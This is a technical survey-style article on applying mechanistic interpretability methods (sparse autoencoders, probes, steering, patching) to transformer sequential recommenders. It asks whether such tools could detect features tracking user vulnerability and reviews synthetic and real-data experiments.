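# Mechanistic interpretability of transformer-based sequential recommenders

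## How sequential recommenders work and what interpretability tools do

A recommender system chooses which items from a large catalogue of films, songs, posts or products to show a person. A sequential recommender does this by reading the person's past interactions in order and predicting the next one. Since 2018, many such systems have used the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, with items in place of words. Pan, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sequential Recommendation*, write the basic task as estimating P(i | S), the probability that a user with interaction history S will next interact with item i.

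Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network's internal quantities represent and how they combine to produce an output. Researchers developed its main tools on language models. These tools might also show whether a recommender has learned to detect signs that a person is vulnerable or struggling to stop, even though nobody labelled either in the data.

### One viewing history, step by step

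*Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (Kang and McAuley, 2018) introduced SASRec, a transformer that turns a person's ordered history, such as watching *Alien*, then *The Thing*, then *Hereditary*, into a ranked list of items. Later designs modify its steps more often than they replace them.

The model first looks up each film in the embedding table, a learned matrix with one row of d numbers for every item in the catalogue. When training starts, the row for *Alien* contains nothing about spaceships or horror. It becomes useful only because training keeps adjusting it until histories that include *Alien* yield better predictions. To each row the model adds a second learned vector for the position in the sequence, because the attention step that follows takes no account of order by itself. The input at position t is therefore

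xₜ = e(itemₜ) + pₜ

where e is the item's row and p the position vector. SASRec keeps only the most recent n actions and pads shorter histories on the left.

Self-attention then moves information between positions. The model multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. At the third position it compares the query for *Hereditary* with the keys of all three films. A softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one, gives

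weight(t, s) = softmax over s of (qₜ·kₛ / √d)

If the three weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, attention adds 0.1v₁ + 0.3v₂ + 0.6v₃ to the vector at the third position. Attention in SASRec is causal, so a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Without that restriction, the second position, which is trained to predict *Hereditary*, could copy the answer from the third position.

Next comes a feed-forward network, which has two small layers with the same weights at every position. Attention alone only forms weighted sums. The feed-forward network sets negative intermediate values to zero, and this nonlinearity lets the model respond to combinations, such as an old science-fiction film together with a recent horror film. Attention and the feed-forward network make up one block, and a model stacks several blocks.

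Each of these steps adds its result to the existing vector, so the hidden state at any layer is a running sum of the input and the outputs of all earlier components. This sum is called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress this property in their survey of mechanistic interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, because it lets researchers split a hidden state into contributions from individual components. The split is only approximate in practice because models also rescale their vectors between steps (layer normalisation).

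After the last block, the vector at the last position is the final hidden state h. The model scores every item i in the catalogue with the dot product h·eᵢ, where eᵢ is the item's vector in the same embedding table used at the input. Suppose each vector has only two numbers and h is (2, 1). If the vector for *Midsommar* is (1.5, 0.5) and the vector for *Toy Story* is (−1, 1), then *Midsommar* scores 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5 and *Toy Story* scores −1. The model recommends the items with the highest scores.

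SASRec computes h afresh from the user's history and stores no separate profile, so everything the model uses about a person when making a recommendation passes through h. Researchers therefore also call h the user embedding. Accuracy did not improve when Kang and McAuley added a separate learned vector for each user. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) trained SASRec models with three blocks and d = 64, so h represents up to 200 of a person's film ratings with 64 numbers. If such a model represents more than 64 concepts in h, their directions may overlap, which researchers call superposition.

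### Five designs, 2018 to 2024

SASRec, from 2018, is the oldest transformer recommender relevant here, and it remains a common test bed. Schirmer and colleagues still used it in 2026. It uses causal attention, reads one item per position, and is trained to predict the next item at every position at once.

A year later, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2019) argued in *BERT4Rec* that people do not consume items in a strict order and that a model should use context from both directions. Their model learns to predict randomly hidden items from the items before and after them. To make a recommendation, it adds a gap at the end of the history and predicts the missing item, passing the hidden state through one extra layer before the dot product with the item embeddings. BERT4Rec outperformed SASRec in the original experiments, but *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential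 Recommendation* (2022) found that later publications disagreed about which model was better and that BERT4Rec's lead depended on training for long enough.

*Generative Sequential Recommendation with GPTRec* (Petrov and Macdonald, 2023) returned to causal attention with GPTRec, which is based on the language model GPT-2. GPTRec can generate a list one item at a time, taking into account the items already on it. It can therefore avoid recommending ten kinds of coffee beans to someone who has just bought a coffee machine. In this mode, GPTRec came close to SASRec on a standard film dataset, scoring 0.105 to SASRec's 0.108 on NDCG@10. This metric ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the true next item ranks higher in the top ten.

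TIGER, introduced by Rajput, Mehta and colleagues (2023) in *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval*, generates the next item instead of scoring items one by one. It gives each item a semantic ID, a short string of codes such as (7, 1, 4) derived from the item's description, and trains a transformer to generate the next item's codes in order. Similar items share their first codes, so what the model learns about one carries over to the others. *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026) describes a series of successors, several of which add signals from user behaviour to the codes. Li, Salah and colleagues (2026) report in *IDs That Mean Something* that Google, Kuaishou and Meta have also deployed semantic IDs as input features in conventional ranking systems.

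HSTU is Meta's generative recommender. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024) reported that HSTU models were running on several surfaces of a platform with billions of users and had improved metrics in online tests by 12.4%. For ranking, HSTU takes a sequence that alternates between items and the user's actions on them, such as a film, "watched to the end", another film, "skipped". It then predicts the user's action on a candidate item. These actions can be detailed. In the Spotify data used in *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), each action records why playback ended, such as the listener skipping the track or leaving the app, and whether the stream began from a playlist or a search.

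HSTU removes the softmax from attention, which affects how it can represent heavy use. Softmax weights always sum to one, so attention can return much the same average after thirty horror films as after three. Zhai and colleagues dropped the softmax because the number of related past interactions strongly indicates how intense a preference is, and because they wanted to predict quantities such as time spent. On synthetic data, restoring the softmax cut the share of cases with the true next item in the top ten from 8.9% to 6.2%. HSTU still applies layer normalisation after the sum, so how much of the raw count remains in the hidden state must be measured in each model.

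The designs also differ in which activations a researcher should examine. In SASRec the obvious choice is the vector h, and in BERT4Rec it is the corresponding vector at the mask token. HSTU holds different information at item positions and at action positions. TIGER has no single vector whose dot product with an item's embedding gives that item's score, because it computes the probability of an item as a product of code probabilities, and the hidden state changes after each code. A result about the "user embedding" of SASRec therefore needs further work before it can be applied to TIGER.

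### From correlation to cause

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on a model's hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. For a hidden state x it computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz + c

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and W, b, D and c are learned. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many hidden states. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty: it charges for the total activation in z and so drives most entries to zero, with λ setting the price. The vector z is longer than x. A hidden state of 64 numbers might get a dictionary of 512 entries, of which a handful are active for any one user. Each column of D is a direction in the model's hidden space and a candidate feature. Barez and colleagues add that the columns usually have a fixed length, since training could otherwise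 shrink z and enlarge D to lower the penalty without any gain in sparsity. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries.

This procedure does not assign meanings to the entries, so a researcher has to. The researcher might sort users by how strongly entry 37 responds to their histories, find that the top users watch slasher films, and label the entry "horror fan". That label rests on a correlation between an activation and a property of the input, and it can be wrong in ways familiar from language models. One is absorption, where a general feature does not activate because a more specific one already covers the case. The "horror fan" entry might then be zero for someone who watches only zombie films. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard for the word "feature", requiring that its activation both predict the concept and causally affect the model's behaviour related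 to that concept. A plausible label is not enough to make an SAE entry a feature by that standard.

A linear probe starts from labels. The researcher collects hidden states for users whose property y is known, say whether they have children, and fits

P(y = 1 | x) = σ(w·x + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. High accuracy on users outside the training set establishes that the information is present in x and that a simple formula can read it. It does not establish that the recommender uses the information. Nor does low accuracy prove absence, because the model may encode the property in a form that a linear formula misses. Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, in which the researcher fits the same probe to meaningless labels: if it does nearly as well there, its success reflects the flexibility of the probe. The larger obstacle for questions about vulnerability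 is practical. A probe needs labelled users, whereas an SAE does not.

Both methods observe the model without changing it, so they cannot separate properties that are correlated in the data. Suppose horror fans watch twice as much as everyone else. An SAE entry that responds to viewing volume will have horror fans among its top users, and a probe for horror will score well by detecting volume. To find out what a direction does, researchers have to change the model's activations along it and see how the recommendations change.

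Steering makes that change by adding a direction v to the hidden state while the model runs:

x* = x + αv

The number α sets the strength and sign. The direction can be a column of an SAE's dictionary, the weight vector w of a probe, or a difference in means. To compute a difference in means, Schirmer and colleagues fed SASRec artificial histories made up only of popular items and others only of obscure ones, averaged the hidden states of each group, and subtracted. They then trained linear probes at every block and position and steered where the probe best separated the two groups, which was usually the last position after the last block. They preferred this to steering inside an SAE because replacing a hidden state with its reconstruction introduces the SAE's errors into the model.

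If increasing α shifts the recommendations as expected, and a random direction of equal length does not shift them in the same way, the steering direction has a causal effect on the output. However, other directions may encode the same concept, as Barez and colleagues point out for language models, and a large α can push the hidden state into one that no real user history would produce. Steering shows how the model responds to an altered hidden state, but it does not establish how the model arrives at its ordinary recommendations.

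Activation patching stays closer to ordinary operation because the new value comes from a real run of the model. The researcher runs two histories, copies one internal value from the second run into the first, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. With M for the chosen output measure, the effect of patching component S is

effect(S) = M(original run) − M(run with S patched)

For the viewer of *Alien*, *The Thing* and *Hereditary*, the score of *Midsommar* minus that of *Toy Story*, written M, is 4.5 in the invented numbers above. In a second history, *Paddington 2* replaces *The Thing*, and M is 2.5. If copying the hidden state at the last position, after the first block, from the second run into the first lowers M to 3.0, the effect is 1.5 out of a possible 2.0. This means that about three quarters of the difference made by the second film has reached the last position by the end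 of the first block, and the rest arrives later. Copying the final h would reproduce the whole difference by construction, so the informative patches are in the middle of the network.

Researchers can use many such patches to map a circuit, the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. The best-known example in language models continues a repeated sequence, predicting C after A B C A B. One attention head writes information about each token into the position after it, and a second head uses that information to find what followed B last time. Researchers test a proposed circuit by removing it, which should damage the behaviour, and by setting everything outside it to values from another input, which should preserve the behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that small circuits rarely pass both tests, and that circuits typically account for 60 to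 80% of the variation in behaviour.

Even a perfect circuit would provide causal evidence only about the model. Patching can show that a hidden value raises the rank of gambling videos, but learning how those videos affect viewers requires studies of people.

### What a model might learn without a label

SASRec, BERT4Rec and GPTRec learn only from interaction sequences. HSTU can also use slowly changing attributes such as demographics and followed creators, and TIGER's codes contain information from item descriptions. Pan and colleagues note that privacy concerns usually keep information about users out of these models. None of the five has a training target for how a user feels or whether the user wants to stop.

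Training favours any internal feature that improves the prediction. If people who have lost control of their viewing leave a recognisable pattern in their histories, a hidden direction that tracks the pattern will lower the error, and the model can learn it without a label. The patterns available to a model depend on its input. SASRec receives the order of items but not their timestamps, so the fact that the last six episodes began after midnight can be inferred only from which episodes they were. HSTU receives the time between interactions and the actions themselves, which gives it far more information.

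The usual scores would not reveal such a direction. Measures like NDCG@10 track whether the next item a person chose was near the top of the list, so the score is the same whether that person was happily finishing a series or had meant to switch off an hour ago. Engagement measures, such as time spent, may even be higher in the second case. A model that had learned to recognise compulsive use would therefore just look slightly better on either measure.

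The title of *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) expresses the hypothesis that a user's vector is a sum of recognisable patterns of behaviour, such as new parent or horror fan, each present to some degree. If that is right, an SAE could list the patterns, and researchers could search them for one that tracks a person's vulnerability. The most likely false positive is a feature that tracks how much someone consumes, regardless of whether they want to. Researchers would need information about the person from outside the model to distinguish it from a vulnerability feature, and they would have to intervene on the model's internals to find out whether either feature affects its recommendations.

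## Theory and synthetic tests of whether the methods should transfer

A vector that summarises a person's purchases may not have the same structure as a language model's hidden state, so we need a reason to expect sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to work on it. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, by Jonathan Kozaczuk and colleagues at Amazon, gives one. It derives what a user embedding should look like under a statistical model of behaviour, then tests on synthetic users whether an SAE can recover the modes used to generate the data.

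### From a mixture of habits to a sum of directions

Suppose there are K behavioural modes, such as dog lover, new parent and horror fan. Each mode k has its own probability distribution pₖ(z) over interactions z: a new parent is likely to buy nappies and unlikely to buy a drone. A user U has a weight wₖ for each mode. The weights are never negative, they sum to one, and most of them are zero. Every interaction is an independent draw from

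p_U(z) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(z)

A user with a weight of 0.7 on "dog lover" and 0.3 on "new parent" shops like a dog lover about 70% of the time and like a new parent the rest of the time. For discrete interactions such as purchases, this model is the same as latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard model of documents, with users as documents and modes as topics.

Now turn each interaction into a vector f(z), for instance the item's row in an embedding table, and average these vectors over the user's history. The expected value of that average is the expected value of f(z) for a single draw. Because p_U is a weighted sum, the expectation splits into the same weighted sum:

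u ≈ Σₖ wₖ dₖ, where dₖ is the expected value of f(z) when z comes from pₖ

The vector dₖ is the centroid of mode k, the average embedding of users whose behaviour all belongs to that mode. A user embedding is a sum of a few centroids, each weighted by that mode's share of the user's behaviour. This is only approximate for a real user because a history is a finite sample. For example, someone with ten purchases may have bought six dog items when the expected number was seven.

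Centroids can overlap for two reasons. First, similar modes have similar centroids. Coffee connoisseurs and home baristas, for example, buy similar things, so their centroids point in similar directions. Second, if there are more modes than embedding dimensions, even unrelated modes have to share directions, which is called superposition. An SAE's decoder, x̂ = Dz + c, has the same form as the sum above, with the columns of D in place of the centroids and the activations z in place of the weights. This is the reason to expect SAEs to work on user embeddings.

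Under this model, an engagement-volume feature should not exist, because averaging, like softmax attention, divides out quantity. This matters for any search for compulsive use. But Kozaczuk and colleagues found such features in the embeddings of real film viewers, so those embeddings contain something the mixture leaves out. One possible source is SASRec's position vectors, whose average depends on the length of the history.

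### Three modes in two dimensions

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, show how three features can fit into a plane if their directions are 120° apart. With invented modes, the three centroids might be:

- horror fan: d₁ = (1, 0)
- new parent: d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- gardener: d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Someone who is only a horror fan is at (1, 0). The dot products with the three centroids are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into (1, 0, 0), the correct weights.

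Mixed users are harder. Someone who is 70% horror fan and 30% new parent sits at 0.7d₁ + 0.3d₂ = (0.55, 0.26). The dot products are now 0.55, −0.05 and −0.5, so after ReLU the horror weight is 0.55 instead of 0.7 and the new-parent weight is 0 instead of 0.3. The original weights can still be recovered, because the formula ReLU(1/3 + 2/3 · dₖ·u) returns exactly 0.7, 0.3 and 0. An SAE can learn such a formula because its encoder has its own weights and a bias. The formula works here because the user's weights sum to one. With a fourth mode in the same plane, different mixtures could land on the same point, and no formula could separate all of them.

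In this example, the sparsity penalty pushes training towards the sparse weights (0.7, 0.3, 0), which are the true ones. The three centroids sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every weight does not change the user's vector. The weights (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) therefore give the same reconstruction error. But the penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights, which is 1.0 for the true weights and 1.6 for the others.

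Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular axes along which the data vary most, and a plane can have only two. With equal numbers of pure horror fans, new parents and gardeners, the variance is the same in every direction, so PCA's choice of axes is arbitrary. If it happens to choose d₁ as the first axis, new parents and gardeners both score −0.5 on it. On the second axis they score 0.87 and −0.87, which makes the two interests look like opposites. These two scores are enough to reconstruct every user perfectly, but neither axis represents new parents alone.

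The difficulty depends heavily on how many modes a person has at once. Shi and colleagues report that for a single linear map to recover every combination of active features, the number of dimensions must grow almost with the square of the number of active features. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation needs only roughly proportional growth. An SAE's encoder is one linear step followed by ReLU, with no search, so good results on people with two or three modes are weak evidence that it will work on people with twenty.

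### Averages, transformers and the last position

The derivation is exact, in expectation, for an average of item vectors, even if a fixed matrix then multiplies that average. Extending it to transformer hidden states requires two more assumptions. The first is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the hidden state at each position is approximately a sum of feature directions. The average over positions would then be approximately such a sum too. The evidence for this hypothesis comes mainly from language models. The second assumption is that a mixed user's expected feature activations are the weighted average of those of the pure modes.

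Attention can break that last assumption, because an item's contribution to a hidden state depends on the other items in the history. Buying an espresso machine and a cot in the same month might activate a feature that neither coffee lovers nor new parents activate on their own. Kozaczuk and colleagues accept this but reply that modes can have any granularity, so a finer or composite feature is still a mode. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test on real users. If any recognisable feature counts as a mode at some granularity, unexpected features are not evidence against the hypothesis unless the test fixes the modes in advance.

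The argument is weakest for the hidden state at the last position, the vector that matters most in practice. SASRec scores items with this vector, as is common in deployed models, but the derivation needs an average and there is none at that position. Kozaczuk and colleagues conjecture that training produces mode structure there anyway, since predicting the next item depends on the whole history, and they leave the question to future work. All their transformer experiments average the final-layer hidden states over positions, but SASRec doesn't use that average to rank items. A feature found in the average is evidence about what the model represents, but it would still have to be connected to the vector that produces the recommendations.

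### Seventy-five known modes

Features found for real users can't be checked for correctness because the users' true modes are unknown. Kozaczuk and colleagues therefore created synthetic users with known modes. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 75 modes, including Drone Pilot, Tea Lover and New Parent, each with a description and example products. The researchers assigned each of 100,000 users two to six modes with random weights. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote a purchase history for each user to match those weights, with 5 to 20% of the orders as noise. The median history had about 55 orders.

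To get the simplest kind of embedding, they passed each product name through a sentence-embedding model and averaged the results for each user. They then projected these 768-dimensional averages onto m random directions, with m between 16 and 128, so that the 75 modes had either too little room or plenty. The SAE had a dictionary of 300 entries. Its competitors included four older methods:

- PCA;
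- FastICA, which looks for directions along which users' values are statistically independent;
- K-Means encoding, which groups users into clusters and describes each person by similarity to the cluster centres;
- non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds every vector from non-negative parts and so needs shifted, non-negative input.

Mode recovery is the share of modes for which some direction in the dictionary has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the true centroid (an angle of about 45° or less). Alignment is the cosine similarity between a user's true and estimated weights, averaged over all users. To get a ceiling on alignment, the researchers fitted the best linear map from embeddings to the true weights, which the other methods never saw.

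On the averaged embeddings, the SAE recovered most modes at every m, while PCA never recovered more than 9%. K-Means encoding stayed near 80% throughout, matching the SAE at m = 16. At a stricter cosine cutoff of 0.8, K-Means beat the SAE at small m (roughly 70% against 47% at m = 16), but the SAE rose to 98% at m = 128 while K-Means barely changed. A larger K-Means with 512 clusters also found more modes than the SAE up to m = 48, but described individual users less well. FastICA overtook the SAE on alignment from m = 48 upwards. The results at very small m deserve some caution because 300 random directions in 16 dimensions would match about a quarter of the modes at the 0.7 cutoff by chance, compared with almost none in 128 dimensions.

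In the more relevant test, the researchers trained a recommender, SASRec, on the synthetic histories and averaged its final hidden states into 256-dimensional embeddings. The table's correlation column gives the median correlation between a feature's activation and the weight of its best-matching mode.

| Method | Alignment | Correlation | Modes recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear ceiling | 0.78 | – | – |
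| SAE | 0.58 | 0.28 | 97% |
| SAE after merging | 0.54 | 0.54 | 95% |
| FastICA | 0.53 | 0.62 | 59% |
| K-Means encoding | 0.45 | 0.30 | 52% |
| LDA on raw purchases | 0.37 | 0.27 | – |
| PCA | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0% |

On SASRec embeddings, the SAE found 73 of the 75 modes. FastICA recovered 59%, down from 95% on averaged product embeddings, and K-Means encoding recovered 52%, down from 79%. The ceiling dropped only from 0.85 to 0.78, so SASRec had kept most of the information about the modes, but in a form that the older methods handled worse. The SAE's lead in alignment is less secure than its lead in recovery, because FastICA again had better alignment when the researchers projected the SASRec embeddings down to between 48 and 128 dimensions.

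They also trained a smaller SASRec, which forced the model itself to compress 75 modes into 64 dimensions. The ceiling fell to 0.58, and the SAE reached 0.41, against 0.36 for FastICA. The SAE still recovered 71% of the modes, while FastICA recovered none. Restricting the population to users of the most popular modes (the top 15, 20 or more) made little difference, with the SAE always reaching about three quarters of the ceiling.

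Recovering a mode's direction is easier than measuring how much of that mode a given person has. A cosine of 0.58 leaves a wide angle between a user's true and estimated profile. An auditor with this SAE could establish that a recommender represents new parents, but would have much weaker evidence about which users it represents that way. The scoring also made the task easier for every method, because it used the true weights to match features to modes. On real data, an auditor has to infer those matches from examples.

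### When one mode becomes several features

The SAE's combination of 97% recovery and a low correlation of 0.28 is a sign of feature splitting, in which several dictionary entries divide one mode between them. Each entry is active for only some of the mode's users, so none tracks the mode's weight closely.

The sparsity penalty can cause this. In the plane example, rebuilding the user at (0.55, 0.26) from the horror and new-parent columns takes activations of 0.7 and 0.3, a total of 1.0. A separate column of length one pointing at this user needs a single activation of 0.61. If there are many such users and the dictionary has spare columns, as one with 300 columns for 75 modes does, training can lower the penalty by giving the combination its own column.

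Kozaczuk and colleagues tried to undo the splitting by merging entries whose columns had a cosine similarity above 0.45. On averaged embeddings with m = 128, the median correlation rose from about 0.35 to about 0.70, which they take to confirm that the splitting was an artefact. On the SASRec embeddings, the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.54, but alignment fell from 0.58 to 0.54 and recovery from 97% to 95%, presumably because some of the merged columns belonged to different modes with similar centroids. Real data has no ground truth for choosing the threshold. On that data, the researchers did not merge columns and chose a sparsity setting that kept them nearly perpendicular.

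FastICA isolated single modes better than even a merged SAE. For each mode at m = 128, the researchers took the feature that best separated its users from everyone else and measured what share of the feature's top users had the mode. The share averaged 75% for FastICA, 53% for a merged SAE and 39% for K-Means encoding. The researchers attribute FastICA's score to how they built the data, because the modes are close to independent, as the method assumes. Real new parents also move house and stop going to the gym, so the advantage may not hold for real users. If someone is searching a recommender for compulsive use, splitting might make the pattern appear as five weak features instead of one strong one, and each might look too unreliable to follow up.

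### The case against trusting SAE features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the shrinking and vanishing in the plane example are general problems. With the same three directions and true feature values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their optimal SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. They prove full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where hardly any input has more than one active feature, and people with two to six modes are well outside that limit. However, the network in their proof is more restricted than the one Kozaczuk and colleagues trained. Its encoder is the transpose of its decoder, and it has no bias or sparsity penalty. The formula that recovered 0.7 and 0.3 above needed a bias, so the theorem gives reason to expect errors on mixed users but does not establish how large they will be.

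*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more damaging result. They placed 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four modern SAE designs. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries for every input, recovered 43%.

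The features in that experiment appeared in anywhere from about 0.0003% to 6% of inputs. If the recovered features were the most common ones, the cutoff was around 3% of inputs. In the 75-mode test, an average mode belongs to about 5% of users, which is above that cutoff. A pattern such as losing control over gambling videos could be far rarer. For rare patterns, the poor recovery in Korznikov's experiment is probably the better guide, even though its setting is more crowded.

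The same researchers then tested whether SAEs trained on real language models need to learn features to score well on the usual metrics. They trained SAEs with some parts fixed at or kept close to their random starting values. In the most successful version, the soft-frozen decoder, each column had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of the 73,728 columns could reach a given true feature under this constraint is practically zero. Yet this SAE scored close to a fully trained one: 0.88 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.66 against 0.72 for isolating known concepts in single entries, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits of the model's behaviour. An SAE whose decoder columns could not move at all scored 0.69 for isolating concepts.

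Korznikov and colleagues' word "match" is a little strong. In their own significance tests, the trained SAEs were better in 21 of 30 comparisons on isolating concepts and in 20 of 30 on targeted edits. But the differences were mostly small, and a dictionary of random directions ought to do much worse if the scores measured feature discovery. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of the method itself.

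*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the standard test suite for language models and found two measures that could fall as an SAE trained for longer, making an untrained SAE look better. Only 7 of 34 measures could reliably distinguish similar SAEs, and four of those measured reconstruction. Producing readable labels and reconstructing well is therefore a fairly easy test for an SAE on a recommender to pass. The 75-mode experiment is stronger evidence than most of what exists for language models because its correct answers are known.

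### How far the reply goes

Kozaczuk and colleagues answered the objection by testing the soft-frozen decoder on their own synthetic users, where they could count recovered modes directly. It matched the ordinary SAE only when the embedding dimension m was small. At m = 16, the dictionary of 300 is about 19 times as large as the embedding, closer to the 32 times used in the language-model experiments. At m = 75, it is only four times as large, and random directions no longer suffice because there are fewer to choose from. The reply is convincing for averaged product embeddings and small dictionaries.

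The published results for the synthetic SASRec embeddings include no frozen decoder. Kozaczuk and colleagues also left it out of their tests on real data, on the grounds that those dictionaries were again only four times the size of the embedding. Their reason is an inference from the ratio, and running the comparison would have taken little compute. A company that trained a much larger dictionary to look for rare patterns would move back towards the conditions in which random directions did well.

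A deeper limit is that the invented users fit the theory by construction. The researchers drew each person's modes and weights from the mixture that the derivation assumes, and a language model turned them into purchases. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes synthetic tests of this kind as a lower bound, because a method that fails when the data really are sums of feature directions is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing is therefore necessary, but it doesn't show that real histories have that form. The purchases a language model invents for a tea lover are also probably more consistent than a real tea lover's. The data were not perfectly clean, since many products appeared under several modes, but the most popular 1% of items made up 51% of purchases, compared with 19% in a real shopping dataset and 9% in MovieLens, a standard set of film ratings.

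Two design choices limit what the experiment can show about compulsive use. First, the researchers shuffled every history before training SASRec, because the mixture model treats interactions as independent draws. The recommender could learn what people buy together but not in what order, so the experiment cannot show whether an SAE would recover patterns such as escalation or repeatedly returning to the same thing after a pause. Second, the language model's output limit cut the longest histories off at 108 orders, about twice the median. The synthetic population therefore lacks the very heavy users of a real platform, among whom one would look for people who are struggling to stop.

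## Sparse autoencoders on the hidden states of trained recommenders

The true modes of real users are unknown, so nearly all researchers have judged SAE features by the items' titles, genres, languages and release years. By that measure, SAEs find interpretable features. It is less clear how much they improve on simpler methods, and these tests could easily miss a feature that tracks the viewer's state rather than the kind of film.

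### From activation to name

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced RecSAE in *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* and revised it in 2026. RecSAE extracts features from a recommender and names them automatically. They tried it on three types of model. BPRMF, a matrix factorisation model, learns one vector per user and one per item. LightGCN, a graph model, also learns these vectors, but mixes each with those of its neighbours in a network linking users to the items they bought. The sequential models were SASRec and TiMiRec, which tries to separate a user's several interests. All four models learn only from interactions, not from text.

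Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on the 64-number user vector that each model produces just before it scores the items. The dictionary has 1,024 entries, and only the eight with the largest activations are kept for each input. Entries outside the top eight get no training signal, so a second loss term trains long-inactive entries to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

To name an entry, the researchers collect the ten cases that activate it most, each consisting of a user's history and the item the model recommends first. They give five of these cases to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, marking every item in the history with a 0 and the recommended item with the entry's activation on a scale up to 10. Llama then completes a sentence beginning "the main thing this neuron does is find". To check the name, the researchers give it to Llama with ten new cases, five in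 which the entry was strongly active and five in which it was inactive, and Llama predicts the activation in each. The share of correct predictions is the name's confidence score, and names that score at least 0.8 count as verified.

In SASRec trained on Amazon grocery purchases, the sparse autoencoder found features for gluten-free baking mixes, baby food and decaffeinated coffee pods. The film model had features for *Star Trek* and romantic comedies, and the music model had features for K-pop, the Beatles and Nordic folk. SASRec's training data did not contain the word "gluten", so it could only have learned to group the gluten-free mixes because the same people buy them.

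The procedure links each name to what the model will recommend next. Because SASRec scores items by dot product, users whose vectors point in similar directions get similar recommendations. A name such as "gluten-free baked goods" is therefore good evidence about the next recommendation but weaker evidence about the user, who may have coeliac disease or may be baking for a friend.

Some names also leave out what the items have in common. One feature of the model trained on Yelp reviews responds most to Bartaco, Hattie B's Hot Chicken and The Stillery, which are all in Nashville. Llama described them as Southern-style places serving American comfort food, but Yelp lists Bartaco as Mexican. Another feature, whose top restaurants are all in Philadelphia, was named "fine dining restaurants that serve French-inspired cuisine". People mostly review restaurants near home, so learning cities should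 help a recommender predict what they will review. Wang and colleagues also ran a cruder method that picks the words most distinctive of a feature's items, and the right city was among the top three words for both features.

### How many names pass

The next table gives the number of distinct names that scored at least 0.8, with the share of the dictionary in brackets. For comparison, the researchers applied the same procedure to the 64 raw numbers in each user vector.

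| Recommender | Grocery, SAE | Grocery, raw | Yelp, SAE | Yelp, raw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BPRMF | 110 (11%) | 5 (8%) | 63 (6%) | 5 (8%) |
| LightGCN | 130 (13%) | 2 (3%) | 74 (7%) | 2 (3%) |
| SASRec | 157 (15%) | 10 (16%) | 173 (17%) | 1 (2%) |
| TiMiRec | 193 (19%) | 10 (16%) | 141 (14%) | 3 (5%) |

The SAE always gives many more verified names, but it also has 16 times as many entries to name. For SASRec, the share that passes is the same as for the raw dimensions on groceries and about ten times as high on Yelp. With only ten test cases, some entries can also pass by chance. Random guessing would get eight or more right about 5% of the time, which amounts to 56 entries in a dictionary of 1,024. Lucky passes are probably rarer than that because Llama is told in its prompt that most activations are zero, but the 63 names for BPRMF on Yelp are still weak evidence. The sequential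 models do better, and Wang and colleagues point out that these models are also generally more accurate recommenders.

Three recommendation experts then rated 100 names, chosen at random from those that had scored above 0.8, on a scale from 1 (irrelevant) to 4 (all items share key similarities). The average rating was 3.89, which is encouraging but is no evidence about the large majority of names that did not score above 0.8. The experts judged only whether a name fitted its items, not whether another name would have fitted better, so "American comfort food" might well have passed. Their agreement was only fair (a kappa of about 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though kappa tends to be low when nearly every rating is the highest one.

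A dictionary can have well-named entries and still leave out much of what the recommender uses. To test for this, Wang and colleagues replaced the user vector with the SAE's reconstruction and measured recommendation quality again. SASRec's NDCG@10 fell from 0.105 to 0.097 on MovieLens and from 0.158 to 0.121 on LastFM. They call performance "largely stable", which is fair for MovieLens but generous for LastFM, where the loss was almost a quarter. Allowing more active entries generally improved the reconstruction but reduced the number of high-confidence names.

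### Genres as a yardstick

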